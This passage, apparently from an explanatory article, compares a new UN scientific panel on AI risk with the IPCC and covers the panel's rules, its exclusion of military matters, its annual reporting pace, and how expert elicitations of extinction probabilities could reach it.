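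The trade-off is that no government has committed itself to the UN panel's findings the way governments do when they approve an IPCC summary line by line. A government that has approved a summary can't easily claim later that the science is one-sided. This may not matter much for an ordinary finding, but an extinction probability is the sort of claim that governments will want to disown as soon as acting on it becomes expensive.

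Companies are another possible source of influence. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. He adds that the resolution creating the UN panel doesn't specify how the panel should set its rules of procedure, whereas the IPCC's member governments decide its conflict-of-interest policy and how it prepares reports. Until the UN panel has such rules, outsiders can't tell how it would decide whether to publish a contested probability.

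The General Assembly also limited the panel to non-military matters, and the panel takes this to exclude chemical and biological risks as far as they concern the military. An estimate of the probability of extinction that left out military AI would miss some of the routes to nuclear war and to an engineered disease. The panel has physicists, doctors, economists and a philosopher, so it covers far more fields than a survey of machine-learning authors, but it can't ask military analysts about the parts of these routes they know best.

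### Keeping up with AI

An IPCC assessment cycle lasts six or seven years, and Oweke says this slow pace is why IPCC reports stand up to scrutiny. The UN panel has to report every year. Between reports, it can issue short briefs on particular topics, which get less scientific review.

Even a year is a long interval between assessments of AI. The figures in the preliminary report go up to May 2026. At the launch on 1 July, a journalist asked about an American government decision on two advanced AI models and said the decision had changed the night before. OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face break-in, among the most relevant evidence on loss of control so far, came later that month. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for good evidence may get it too late to use.

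The delay matters less for some estimates than for others. The probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 changes whenever AI advances faster or slower than people expected. But the probability that an engineered disease would kill a tenth of humanity, assuming a capable attacker released it, doesn't depend on recent AI product launches. About two years passed between the publication of the main ice-sheet elicitation and the IPCC's use of it, and the ice hardly changed in that time. An AI assessment body could likewise review estimates for the later links every few years and update only the first one or two links annually.

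### Getting an elicitation to the panel

The IPCC has a way to obtain evidence that it can't produce itself. Climate-modelling centres around the world run a common set of experiments under a separate research programme and time them so the results are ready for the next assessment. The IPCC doesn't direct the modelling, but everyone involved knows what its authors will need and when.

The UN panel could encourage elicitations in the same way. It would state which links it lacks estimates for and what it expects of a good study, such as seed questions, published individual answers and results under several pooling rules. Universities or research institutes would then run the studies. This would also separate the people who produce a probability from the people who judge it, which neither a survey nor a Delphi panel does. The UN panel's members could assign low confidence to an estimate without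 having to agree on a better one.

According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page, the panel's next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, which leaves little time for an elicitation. The experts in the European and American reactor-accident project needed weeks just to prepare their answers, and SSHAC studies take years. An elicitation of the whole chain won't be ready by May 2027, but one link might be if a research group has already begun recruiting experts. The panel could currently cite almost nothing on the later links.
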